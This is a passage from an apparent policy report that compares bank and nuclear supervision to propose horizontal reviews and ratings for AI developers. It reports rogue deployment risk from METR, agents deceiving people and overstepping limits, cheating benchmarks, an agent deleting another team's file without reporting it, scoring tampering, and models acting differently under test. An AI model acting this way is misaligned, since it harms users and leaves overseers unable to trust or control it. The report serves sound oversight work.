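5. Each bank gets private feedback at an exit meeting and in a letter, which lists any weaknesses it must correct.
6. The Federal Reserve may publish general lessons for the industry.

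The panel does the most to make the comparison fair, because without it the same weakness could lead to a formal finding at one bank and a passing remark at another.

### The review of bankers' bonuses

The best-documented case followed the financial crisis that began in 2007, which bonus schemes had helped to cause. A loan officer whose bonus depended on this year's revenue could earn more by making risky loans, even if the borrowers later defaulted. In October 2009, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced a coordinated examination of such schemes at 28 large banking organisations. Its public report, *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), covers 25.

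More than 150 people from the Federal Reserve and other agencies took part, including economists and lawyers. They collected each bank's pay policies and its self-assessment against the agencies' new guidance. They met senior executives and the directors responsible for pay. At some banks, they also examined how bonuses worked in practice in trading and mortgage lending.

The comparison showed that, at the start, none of the banks had a well-developed strategy for adjusting bonuses for risk. Most paid little attention to the incentives of anyone below the top executives, although thousands of employees at a large bank could take risks. An examiner who saw only one bank might have accepted this as normal.

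Each bank received its own assessment, wrote a plan to correct its weaknesses, and revised the plan after supervisors commented on it. The public report described good practices without naming the banks that used them. For example, a few banks had begun to calculate bonuses only after deducting a charge for the risk of running short of cash in a crisis.

By October 2011, the banks were deferring more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay on average, and almost all could cut some employees' deferred pay if losses were large. The Federal Reserve concluded that every bank had made progress but had more to do. However, it was judging its own project, and new international standards were pushing banks in the same direction, so the review was probably not the only cause of the progress.

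The Federal Reserve published the problems it found across the industry but declined to compare the banks by name, saying that practices varied too much and were changing too fast for a snapshot to be reliable. The law firm Davis Polk described the published findings as "highly general".

The Federal Reserve has since become more reluctant to run these reviews. Under the April 2026 principles of Guynn and Williams, staff who supervise large banks may conduct one only if a senior official decides that its benefits outweigh its costs. Federal Reserve staff are updating the programme's manuals to match the principles.

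Comparing companies can take a lot of staff. The bonus review involved about six people per bank, though many of them probably worked on it only part-time. At the same ratio, a review of five AI developers would involve 30 people, nearly a quarter of the 131 staff in the middle estimate for an AI supervisor.

But comparing firms should bring greater benefits in AI than in banking. According to the Federal Reserve guide, examiners do not need to compare firms when both the supervisor's expectations and the range of industry practice are well understood. Neither is well understood for AI developers. A supervisor could use its first horizontal reviews to learn what good practice is before it writes detailed standards. The bonus review also began before the agencies had finished their guidance. In ARI's fictional account of AI supervision, the regulator uses findings from every developer to raise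 the minimum standards, and developers then have 60 days to update their safety frameworks.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published one report covering all four after the companies had agreed on which non-public information it could disclose.

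METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially in the following months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

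These conclusions describe the industry as a whole. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also considers assessing a company periodically much more promising than assessing a single model at release. But METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies", so its public report does little to show which company has the best safeguards.

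Any of the companies could also have left the pilot without public notice at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. They could remove or anonymise any of that information in the public report. METR says they removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, but deciding what was important involved subjective judgement. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the report.

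The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. But because it wanted to stay on good terms with them, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. A supervisor with legal powers could set those standards and, most importantly, stop companies from withdrawing from an assessment without public notice. The company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to withdraw, and if it does, the results for the remaining companies make the industry look safer than it is.

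### Comparing developers from outside

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that does not depend on developers' willingness to open their offices. It publishes results from 17 sets of tests and keeps the test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

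The cheating rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but smaller ones might be. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. The ranking also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

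Google's models scored from 8.0% to 62.8%, so one model's score is a poor guide to how well its developer manages risk. The tracker also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, or show whether the company's monitors would catch an agent that cheated.

An index of published policies, such as *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), compares what developers promise. It is easy to update and can reveal a missing commitment even at a company that would never admit an examiner. But a developer can raise its score by writing a better document, whether or not its staff follow it.

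| Comparison | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's horizontal review | One practice, as staff carry it out | Anything outside its scope |
| METR's pilot | Risks from internal agents at four companies | Information that companies withheld from METR |
| Gray Swan's tracker | How models behave in the same tests | Internal-only models, monitoring and staff decisions |
| Index of published policies | Written commitments | Whether the company keeps them |

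A supervisor could use the outside comparisons to choose what to review. If several developers' agents had high cheating rates, for instance, that would be a good reason to examine how all of those developers train and monitor their agents.

### When companies count differently

Cheating rates from Britain's state-run testing institute, AISI, and from Gray Swan cannot be compared directly because the two organisations count different things as cheating. AISI uses the word without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tests included shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions. Gray Swan tests a wider range of work and counts an agent as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should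 respect.

Companies' internal figures are likely to differ even more. Suppose a supervisor asks two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, what share of the alerts about their internal agents they review. Alder answers 98% and Birch 60%. The examiners then find that Alder counts an alert as reviewed when another AI model has read it, while Birch counts only those that a person has read within 24 hours.

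| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own figure | 98% | 60% |
| All alerts that a person read within 24 hours | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Serious alerts that a person read within 24 hours | 190 of 200 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Alder's staff read nearly all of its serious alerts, while Birch's staff are slow to read almost a third of theirs. Alder still looks much worse under Birch's definition, because its monitor raises ten times as many alerts, most of them trivial. The supervisor would have reached the wrong conclusion if it had imposed a common definition without asking what the figure was for.

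The supervisor should therefore define the terms itself, ask for raw counts instead of percentages, and test its questions on one or two developers before sending them to the rest. Examiners can then recalculate the answers from a sample of records. To agree on what counts as serious, every team could grade the same batch of alerts and discuss the differences before grading its own company's alerts.

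### Pressure towards the average

Comparison can make companies converge on whatever most of them already do. A developer below the average has a reason to improve, but one above it may conclude that it is spending too much on safety. The average can also be bad, as it was when no bank had a sound way to adjust bonuses for risk.

Guynn and Williams tell Federal Reserve staff to measure banks against supervisory expectations rather than against the best bank in the group. This keeps a bank from being criticized merely because a competitor does more. The approach works less well where a supervisor has few settled expectations, as with AI. In that case, examiners should ask whether each developer's practice adequately controls a specific danger. If none does, they should issue a finding to every developer, including the best.

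Convergence is also a risk, because a flaw in one monitoring method could affect every developer that adopts it. The Federal Reserve avoided a single formula for bonuses because a method that worked at one bank might fail at another. An AI supervisor could likewise require a result, such as a person reading every serious alert within a day, and let developers choose how to achieve it. In ARI's story, the regulator goes further and requires every developer to use a minimum testing method. That would raise standards at the weakest developers, but the supervisor would have to revise the method as models changed.

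### Competitors and antitrust law

Developers may fear that a competitor will learn their methods through the supervisor. This risk is greatest if the same specialists test every developer, as in ARI's plan, because they cannot forget what they saw at earlier ones. Feedback can also reveal more than the supervisor intends. Guynn and Williams want the banks in a review to receive confidential comparisons with one another. Such comparisons are fairly safe with 25 banks. But in a review of two AI developers, each could work out the other's score from the average and its own. With five, each could calculate only the average of the other four, but it might still guess which competitor had the highest score.

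The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to give each developer its own results and a broad rating, such as "adequate" or "needs work", without giving averages or describing other developers' systems. The supervisor can publish a lesson once it applies to several developers. The most sensitive material would need stricter rules on sharing findings.

Developers can also gain from comparison. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how the two companies tested each other's models. Anthropic said such tests work better when organisations compare notes, because no single team can think of every useful scenario. Many safety methods give a competitor little commercial advantage, so the supervisor could ask a developer's permission to share a good one with other developers.

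Antitrust law raises a different concern, because it forbids competitors from coordinating on matters such as prices and output, even through a third party. The risk is low when each developer separately answers a compulsory request from a government agency, since the developers have made no agreement with one another. The risk would grow if they met to agree on their answers, or if the feedback revealed when competitors planned to release their next models.

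Under US healthcare guidance in force until 2023, antitrust agencies generally did not challenge surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, each figure came from at least five providers, and no provider accounted for more than 25% of any figure. These conditions are a useful rule of thumb, but few statistics about frontier AI would meet the last two, because there are only about five developers and they differ greatly in size. The supervisor should therefore leave prices, customer terms and release dates out of its feedback.

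If a review shows that every developer needs a new safeguard, a public rule carries less antitrust risk than an agreement among the developers. The statute could protect companies from antitrust liability for answering the supervisor's questions, without exempting any side agreements between them. A private assessor such as METR would not automatically have that protection, so it has more reason to be careful about what one company can learn from it about another.

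## How do supervisory ratings work, and could AI developers be rated?

A supervisory rating condenses what examiners know about one company into a few scores, whereas a horizontal review compares one practice at several companies. Laws and agency rules attach consequences to the scores. US bank regulators have used a common rating system since 1979, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has graded reactors by colour since 2000. No government appears to rate AI developers. A supervisor could do so with today's methods, and the scores would help it decide where to send examiners and when to step in, but they would not measure how likely a developer is to cause a disaster.

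### How CAMELS works

Bank examiners score six components from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The components' initials spell CAMELS.

| Component | What examiners ask |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Could the bank absorb heavy losses? |
| Asset quality | Are borrowers likely to repay their loans? |
| Management | Do directors and managers understand the bank's risks and control them? |
| Earnings | Does the bank earn enough, from sources that will last? |
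| Liquidity | Could it raise cash quickly if depositors withdrew their money? |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How badly would a change in interest rates or other prices hurt it? |

Examiners also give the bank an overall score, the *composite*, on the same scale. The table summarises the definitions in the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), the official name for CAMELS.

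| Composite | Condition of the bank | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses | Routine supervision |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that managers are able and willing to correct | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses that managers may be unable or unwilling to correct in time | More than normal supervision, perhaps enforcement |
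| 4 | Serious problems that managers are not resolving; failure is a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement in most cases |
| 5 | Problems beyond managers' control; failure is highly probable | Continuous attention, while the bank needs immediate outside help |

The step from 2 to 3 matters most, because a bank with a 3 loses privileges that the law gives to sound banks. The two scores differ in how serious the weaknesses are and whether managers will deal with them, but neither means that the bank is likely to fail. Suppose two banks have each lent too much to property developers. At one, managers noticed the problem themselves, stopped new lending and raised more capital, so examiners could reasonably give it a 2. At the other, managers deny the problem and have missed two deadlines for reducing the loans, so it might get a 3 even though its loans are no worse.

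The composite is rarely more than one grade better than the worst of the six components, because one weakness can be enough to make a bank fail. Under the 1996 definitions, a bank with a composite of 2 generally has no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 has none worse than 4. A bank that scores 2 on five components and 5 on liquidity may be unable to pay its depositors next week, so it could expect a composite of 4 at best, even though its scores average 2.5.

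Examiners also give some components more weight than others. *Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, an older FDIC guide, explains that management counts heavily because poor oversight can affect every part of a bank. Asset quality also counts for more because bad loans have a "domino" effect, for example by reducing the bank's earnings and then its capital.

### What a poor score costs a bank

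A community bank generally needs a satisfactory rating before regulators will let it merge or open a branch, according to Independent Banker's *Comment letter to the Fed and FDIC on RFI concerning CAMELS ratings*. Federal law treats a bank as "well managed" only if it has a composite rating of 1 or 2 and at least a satisfactory management score. That status lets its parent company make certain acquisitions without asking the Federal Reserve first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives federal regulators propose sweeping supervisory changes* (2026) adds that ratings can affect a bank's exposure to enforcement.

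The bank also pays more for deposit insurance. For many banks, the FDIC sets the price partly from a weighted average of the component scores. An average makes sense here, since a slightly riskier bank should pay a slightly higher price.

Finally, a poor rating leads to more supervision. The National Credit Union Administration's *Composite Rating* explains that credit unions with worse scores receive more supervision hours because they pose a greater risk to the agency's insurance fund. Small banks with good scores can qualify for the 18-month examination cycle. An interim rule described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) made more of them eligible in September.

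### The 2026 revision

On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators agree on common standards, announced the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The FFIEC (2026) said the new version keeps the basic structure but focuses scores on risks that would materially affect a bank's financial condition.

Banks had complained that examiners gave too much weight to management. The agencies studied ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. In May, the council proposed several changes in the Federal Register (2026):

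- Examiners would no longer give management "special consideration" when they set the composite.
- They would generally give a management score of 3 or worse only if poor risk management had created "material financial risk" for the bank. They could also do so if the bank had unreliable financial reports, had failed to safeguard its assets or had significantly broken the law.
- They would stop scoring how well managers respond to auditors and supervisors, and whether the bank has capable successors ready.
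- They could not give a composite of 4 for poor risk management alone, unless it had damaged the bank's finances or created material financial risk.

These changes would make it harder to give a 3 to the property lender whose managers missed their deadlines. Examiners could no longer base the rating on the managers' stubbornness and would have to show that the loans themselves threatened the bank.

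Like opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule before them, critics argued that examiners would miss early signs of trouble. Rossi (2026) made this argument about management in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*. A comment summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) warned that the focus on material financial risk could replace forward-looking judgement with a lagging indicator. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the central term, "material financial risk", was legally ambiguous, according to Campbell's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026).

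The council can only recommend the revision, so each agency has to adopt it separately. The OCC expects to issue a proposal shortly, and its examiners will keep using the current system until the agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

An AI supervisor should keep the older emphasis on management. Bank examiners can also use five other components, which are based largely on financial figures. An AI supervisor could not, so how managers respond to warnings may be some of its best evidence.

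### Separate ratings for the largest bank groups

The Federal Reserve uses another system for the parent companies of large banks, mainly those with at least $100 billion in assets. As it explained in the Federal Register (2025), it scores three components: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each is graded Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 or Deficient-2, and there is no composite rating.

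Until 16 January 2026, a company with a Deficient grade in any component was not "well managed". Now a company can keep that status if one of its three grades is Deficient-1, but two Deficient-1 grades or a single Deficient-2 still disqualify it. The Federal Reserve also dropped its presumption that a company with a Deficient-1 would face enforcement, and now decides each case on its facts.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the change by six votes to one (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Revisions to Large Financial Institution Rating System*, 2025). Governor Barr dissented. *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025) gives the example of a company with a conditional grade for capital and a Deficient-1 for governance. That company could have material weaknesses in capital planning and serious faults in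 cybersecurity, internal audit and anti-money-laundering controls, and would still count as well managed.

Barr also considered the change unlawful because the law requires any management rating a company receives to be satisfactory, and he saw the governance and controls component as in effect a management rating. The Federal Reserve holds that all three components cover some part of management, so none is a management rating. Barr would have preferred a composite rating, which would let examiners weigh everything together instead of counting deficient grades.

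The change had a large effect on the published figures. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve finalizes updates to its large financial institutions LFI supervisory ratings* reported Federal Reserve staff's calculation that about 47% of large institutions were not well managed under the old rule. *LFI revamp gives banks best ratings yet* reported that about 80% were well managed on 31 January, the highest share in the public data. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, called this a sharp increase from 2024.

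Few banks could have improved that much in the three months after the vote, so the new definition probably explains much of the rise. Examiners may also have raised some grades, since the number of formal findings halved. Anyone who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that the banks had become much safer.

### How the NRC colours a reactor's performance

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process divides a plant's safety into seven *cornerstones*:

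| Cornerstone | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | Faults that could start an accident, such as a sudden loss of power |
| Mitigating systems | Pumps, generators and other equipment that would limit an accident |
| Barrier integrity | The fuel casing, cooling system and containment building that hold in radiation |
| Emergency preparedness | Plans and drills for protecting people nearby |
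| Occupational radiation safety | Workers' exposure to radiation |
| Public radiation safety | The public's exposure during normal operation |
| Security | Protection against sabotage and theft |

The NRC judges the cornerstones using two kinds of evidence. The first is *performance indicators*, which are figures that the operator reports every quarter and inspectors verify. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is most of a year. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red.

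*Inspection findings* are weaknesses that the operator could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Analysts estimate how much each weakness raised the core damage frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that damages the core.

| Colour | Estimated rise in yearly core damage frequency |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 10^-6 (one in a million) |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
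| Red | More than 10^-4 (one in 10,000) |

The NRC uses a similar scale, with thresholds ten times lower, for weaknesses that could let radiation escape early in an accident. Some weaknesses, such as a poor evacuation plan, do not change the chance of core damage. The NRC grades findings on emergency planning, radiation exposure and security with separate decision tables, which rely more on categories and judgement.

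The NRC's process has no score for management. Inspectors instead record whether a finding stems from a wider problem, such as staff errors, slow correction of known faults or a workplace where people are afraid to raise concerns. If the same cause keeps recurring, the NRC looks into it.

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the NRC to revise the process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks, with final rules due within 18 months. The thresholds here and the responses in the next table were in force when he signed the order, and some may have changed since.

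### From colours to consequences

The NRC combines a reactor's colours in a table called the *Action Matrix*, which sets the response in advance. The version below is simplified.

| Column | Results | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Baseline inspections only; the operator corrects its own weaknesses |
| 2 | One or two white | An extra inspection to check that the operator found the cause and corrected it |
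| 3 | One yellow, or three white in the same broad area | A deeper inspection, including the NRC's own check for similar faults elsewhere |
| 4 | One red, several yellow, or a serious weakness that persists | A broad inspection of the plant, usually with an order or a written commitment to specific corrections |
| 5 | Overall performance is unacceptable | The reactor may not operate; the NRC may change, suspend or revoke the licence |

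Suppose an emergency water pump fails its quarterly test at a plant where everything else is green. The manufacturer had advised replacing one of the pump's parts every ten years, but the operator had left it in for 14. The operator could have prevented the failure, so this counts as a finding.

Analysts then estimate the risk. With the pump working, the reactor's core damage frequency is 2 × 10^-5 per year. Without it, the figure would be 8 × 10^-5, a rise of 6 × 10^-5 for as long as the pump is out of order. Nobody knows exactly when the part broke, only that the pump passed a test 90 days earlier. In such cases analysts normally assume that the fault lasted for half the interval, here 45 days:

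> 6 × 10^-5 × 45/365 = 7.4 × 10^-6

The finding is white, and the reactor moves to column 2. The operator can challenge the finding before the NRC makes it final. The operator might show that staff could have connected a portable pump in time, which would halve the estimate to 3.7 × 10^-6. A finding at that level is still white, so the extra inspection goes ahead. The finding stays in the matrix at least until the operator passes that inspection.

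If tests on the part showed that it broke just after the last successful test, the pump would have been out of order for all 90 days. The estimate would then be 1.5 × 10^-5, which is yellow, and the reactor would go straight to column 3. The calculation still requires judgement, but it shows exactly which assumption the NRC and the operator disagree about and how much that assumption changes the result.

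### An illustrative rating for an AI developer

An AI supervisor could use the same 1 to 5 scale as CAMELS with components suited to AI:

| Component | What examiners would ask |
|---|---|
| Evaluation quality | Would the developer's tests reveal a dangerous ability or tendency? |
| Security | Could an outsider, an employee or an AI agent steal or misuse a model? |
| Control of internal deployment | Can staff see what their own agents do, limit it and stop it? |
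| Governance | Do warnings reach someone with the power and willingness to act? |
| Incident handling | Does the developer notice incidents, report them and prevent a repeat? |

A 2 would mean moderate weaknesses that the developer is already correcting. A 3 would mean a weakness that could contribute to serious harm, or one that the developer is slow to correct. A 4 would mean a serious weakness that nobody has under control, and a 5 would mean an immediate danger to the public.

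Elm is another invented developer. Its examiners reach these scores:

| Component | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation quality | 2 | Tests resemble real use; two were too short, and Elm is extending them |
| Security | 2 | A simulated attack from outside failed; some former employees' accounts were still open |
| Control of internal deployment | 4 | Agents can approve each other's requests for wider access, and nobody reads alerts at weekends |
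| Governance | 3 | Safety staff reported the access problem in March, but it did not reach the board until June |
| Incident handling | 2 | Elm reported its known incidents on time and corrected the causes, but kept incomplete records |

Elm's scores average 2.6, which rounds to a composite of 3, but the average is a poor reason for that composite. A second developer, Fir, might score 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3, which also averages 2.6. Fir has several ordinary weaknesses, but it could get a composite of 2 under the CAMELS pattern because none of its scores is worse than 3. Elm could not get a 2 because one of its scores is a 4.

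Changing the weights would not solve the problem. If control of internal deployment counted three times as much as each of the other components, Elm's average would rise only to 3.0. The average would reach 3.5 only if that component counted ten times as much as each of the others.

There is a good case for giving Elm a 4, because its worst weakness also casts doubt on its better scores. The security test simulated an attack from outside, but an agent that could obtain wider access might copy a model from within. The good score for incident handling covers only incidents that staff noticed. Nobody was watching at weekends, so Elm might have had an incident in May that it still doesn't know about.

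The choice between 3 and 4 should depend on what Elm's managers do next, as the choice between 2 and 3 often does at a bank. If they close the access route within days, assign weekend staff and search the old logs for missed incidents, a 3 would be fair. If they argue that the restriction would slow research and ask for six months, the supervisor should give a 4.

To make the scores matter, the supervisor could publish its responses in advance:

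| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Composite of 1 or 2 | Ordinary examinations |
| Composite of 3 | An extra examination of every component scoring 3 or worse, and a correction plan approved by the board within 30 days |
| Composite of 4 | No new models in internal use until examiners confirm the corrections |
| Composite of 5 | Suspension of the dangerous activity, and possible loss of the licence |
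| Any component at 4 or 5 | Immediate limits on the activity concerned, whatever the composite |

The last row prevents the outcome Barr described, in which good grades elsewhere make up for a serious deficiency. Elm would have to restrict its agents' access at once whether its composite was a 3 or a 4. The supervisor and Elm could still argue over which rating it deserved, but the answer would affect only Elm's next model.

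### What the scores could not measure

Elm's 4 would rest on much less evidence than a reactor's yellow finding, though it would look as precise. NRC analysts can estimate the risk from a broken pump because engineers have recorded failures of similar equipment for decades and have mapped the sequences of faults that could damage a core. Nobody has comparable data on how often AI monitors fail. Some AI models, unlike pumps, also behave differently when they are being tested.

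The NRC's own practice offers a partial answer, since it gives colour ratings to findings on security and emergency planning without estimating core damage. An AI supervisor could similarly grade a weakness by how many independent safeguards remained to prevent serious harm. At Elm, if an agent had gained wider access on a Saturday, no human would have checked it until Monday. That weakness would be less serious if a separate control still prevented any agent from copying model weights.

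Counting safeguards has its own weakness, because two that look independent may fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10% do and the second monitor adds nothing. Examiners would need to test the monitors together before counting them as two safeguards.

A good score could also falsely reassure people. A 2 for evaluation quality means only that the developer tests its models well, and a well-tested model can still be dangerous. Investors, customers and ministers would probably pay more attention to the number than to its definition. The score could become outdated within weeks if the developer began to use a stronger model. Each rating should therefore name the models and uses it covers, and lapse when those change substantially.

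Bank regulators can compare their ratings with a long record of bank failures, but an AI supervisor would have almost no comparable record. Even if five developers went ten years without a disaster, the true chance of one could still be nearly 6% per developer per year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The supervisor could instead test its ratings against smaller events. If developers rated 2 for incident handling did not notice planted test incidents faster than those rated 4, the supervisor would need to redefine that component.

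Companies may also try to raise their scores instead of improving safety. The bank regulators acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that banks might neglect risk management practices that don't affect their ratings. They expected the harm to be modest, but AI developers could neglect such practices more easily because so many have no agreed measure. If examiners scored the share of alerts that a person opened, staff could open them all without reading any. A developer could also improve a score based on the number of incidents by doing less to detect them.

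To make the ratings harder to game, examiners could plant test alerts without warning and check how staff respond. They could also score how well a developer handled its incidents rather than how many it reported. Examiners would need to be free to change their tests each year, but the definitions of the scores should stay the same for as long as possible.

The supervisor could also face pressure to relax its standards. When nearly half of the large bank groups failed to qualify as well managed, the Federal Reserve changed the standard. Defenders of the change can reasonably argue that most of those companies were sound and the old rule was too strict. But if three of five AI developers received a 4, they would make a similar argument, and the supervisor would have less evidence to answer it. Examiners who expected that dispute might hesitate to give a 4. Fixed definitions and written reasons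 would help them hold to a score, as would review by a second team of examiners before the developer saw it.

### What a rating could still do

A supervisor can tell that Elm's agents need more attention than Fir's without knowing the probability of a disaster. If it had 11 resident examiners at each of five developers, it could move two from each of two stronger companies to Elm, giving Elm 15 until the weakness was gone. The scores would also help the supervisor defend that choice to a developer that complained of unequal treatment.

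Fixed responses would also spare examiners from having to negotiate the consequences of a serious weakness with a company that knew more than they did and had a strong reason to delay. If the supervisor had already announced how it would respond to a rating of 4, the developer could dispute the evidence but not bargain over the response. The developer would also know which improvements would lift the restriction. Because a fixed response will sometimes be too harsh or too weak, the supervisor should be able to depart from it, as the NRC can depart from the Action Matrix with approval from senior officials, but only with written reasons.

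A series of ratings would also show change over time. If Elm scored 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 six months later, its mean would have moved only from 2.6 to 2.4. The components would show that Elm had improved its governance and its control of its agents, but that its security had worsened, perhaps because it had moved security staff to the urgent repairs. The components deserve more attention than the composite because they would show examiners where to look next.

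The record is useful only while the definitions stay the same. When the supervisor changes them, it should rate every developer under both the old and new versions for at least one cycle. If the Federal Reserve had published both figures for January 2026, readers could have seen how much of the jump to 80% came from the new rule.

### Should the public see the scores?

Bank regulators share a bank's CAMELS ratings with its directors and senior managers but not with the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts most of its colour ratings online but withholds details of security weaknesses. Morgan Lewis reported that some commenters on the CAMELS revision wanted regulators to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days.

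The usual argument for keeping ratings secret is weaker for AI developers than for banks. News of a bad rating could start a run on a bank and cause the failure that examiners were trying to prevent. An AI developer has no depositors, though customers and investors might leave. Publishing ratings would give managers another reason to correct weaknesses, and it would let outsiders ask why the supervisor had tolerated a rating of 4 for two years. But it would also make bad ratings more damaging, so developers would contest more of them and tell examiners less. A low security rating might also attract attackers.

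Delaying publication would be a reasonable compromise. The supervisor could publish the composite rating and its own response after 90 days, and the component scores once the developer had corrected the worst weaknesses. It should announce any restriction on a model already in public use immediately, because any customers who depend on the model would need to know why it had changed.

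## How do bank and nuclear regulators keep what they learn confidential?

US bank regulators keep almost everything their examiners learn secret, and forbid a bank to reveal even the rating they give it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its inspection reports and most of its findings about reactors, and withholds mainly trade secrets and security details. Banks and nuclear operators must both by law admit officials and answer their questions, so comparing the two regimes shows what secrecy adds when access is already guaranteed.

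### What a bank may not reveal

Bank regulators call the material they keep secret *confidential supervisory information* (CSI). The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (12 CFR 261, on eCFR) define CSI to include any non-public information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains while supervising a bank, and anything derived from it. Examples are examination reports, ratings, letters to the bank, and lines in the bank's own board minutes that reveal what an examiner thought.

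A bank can still share its ordinary business documents after an examiner has read them, provided it reveals nothing about the examination. If it gives the Federal Reserve a copy of its lending plan, that copy is confidential supervisory information (CSI), but the bank can show the original to anyone. A separate law requires regulators to publish final enforcement orders, but the findings that led to them stay confidential.

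Confidential supervisory information (CSI) remains the Federal Reserve's property even when the bank holds it. In 12 CFR 4, the OCC likewise claims ownership of a wider category, "non-public OCC information". Ownership gives the agency a legal basis for controlling who sees a document and for demanding it back.

A bank may show confidential supervisory information to its directors, employees, lawyers and auditors when its business requires this, and to consultants who agree in writing to protect it. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) removed the need for prior approval to share it with consultants and other contractors. Anyone else who wants the information must show a "substantial need" that outweighs the reasons for secrecy. In 2013, Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* listed potential buyers and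 directors' liability insurers among those a bank could not share it with, although both would find a rating very useful.

Regulators can keep bad ratings secret only if they also stop banks from announcing good ones. A bank with a good rating has a reason to advertise it, but if eight of the ten banks in a city announced a rating of 1 or 2, depositors would assume that the other two had done worse.

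### Requests from the public and from courts

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers material in or related to examination, operating or condition reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. The exemption is meant to prevent bank runs and encourage banks to cooperate with their supervisors, according to court decisions cited by the OCC (2026). One court found that the words "related to" cast "a wide net of non-disclosure". An agency can still choose to publish exempt material, as the Federal Reserve did with many of its records on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed in 2023.

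Someone suing a bank can try to get the same records through the court. The *bank examination privilege* lets the regulator withhold examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations. It does not protect facts, and a judge can set it aside for good cause, for example if the records are important to a serious case and no other evidence could replace them. Only the regulator can assert the privilege, so a bank cannot use it to withhold a report that the regulator is willing to release.

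A bank employee who receives a subpoena for confidential supervisory information (CSI) must tell the Federal Reserve, appear in court and "respectfully decline" to answer. The employee must continue to decline even if the court orders an answer, unless a federal court gives the order after the Federal Reserve has had a chance to object. The employee may therefore have to disobey a state judge to comply with the Federal Reserve's rules.

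The privilege is also less dependable than banks might expect. As *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* explains, judges created it and Congress has never put it in a statute. Federal courts therefore apply it in cases under federal law, but generally follow state rules on privilege when the claims arise under state law. The article gives two examples of the odd results:

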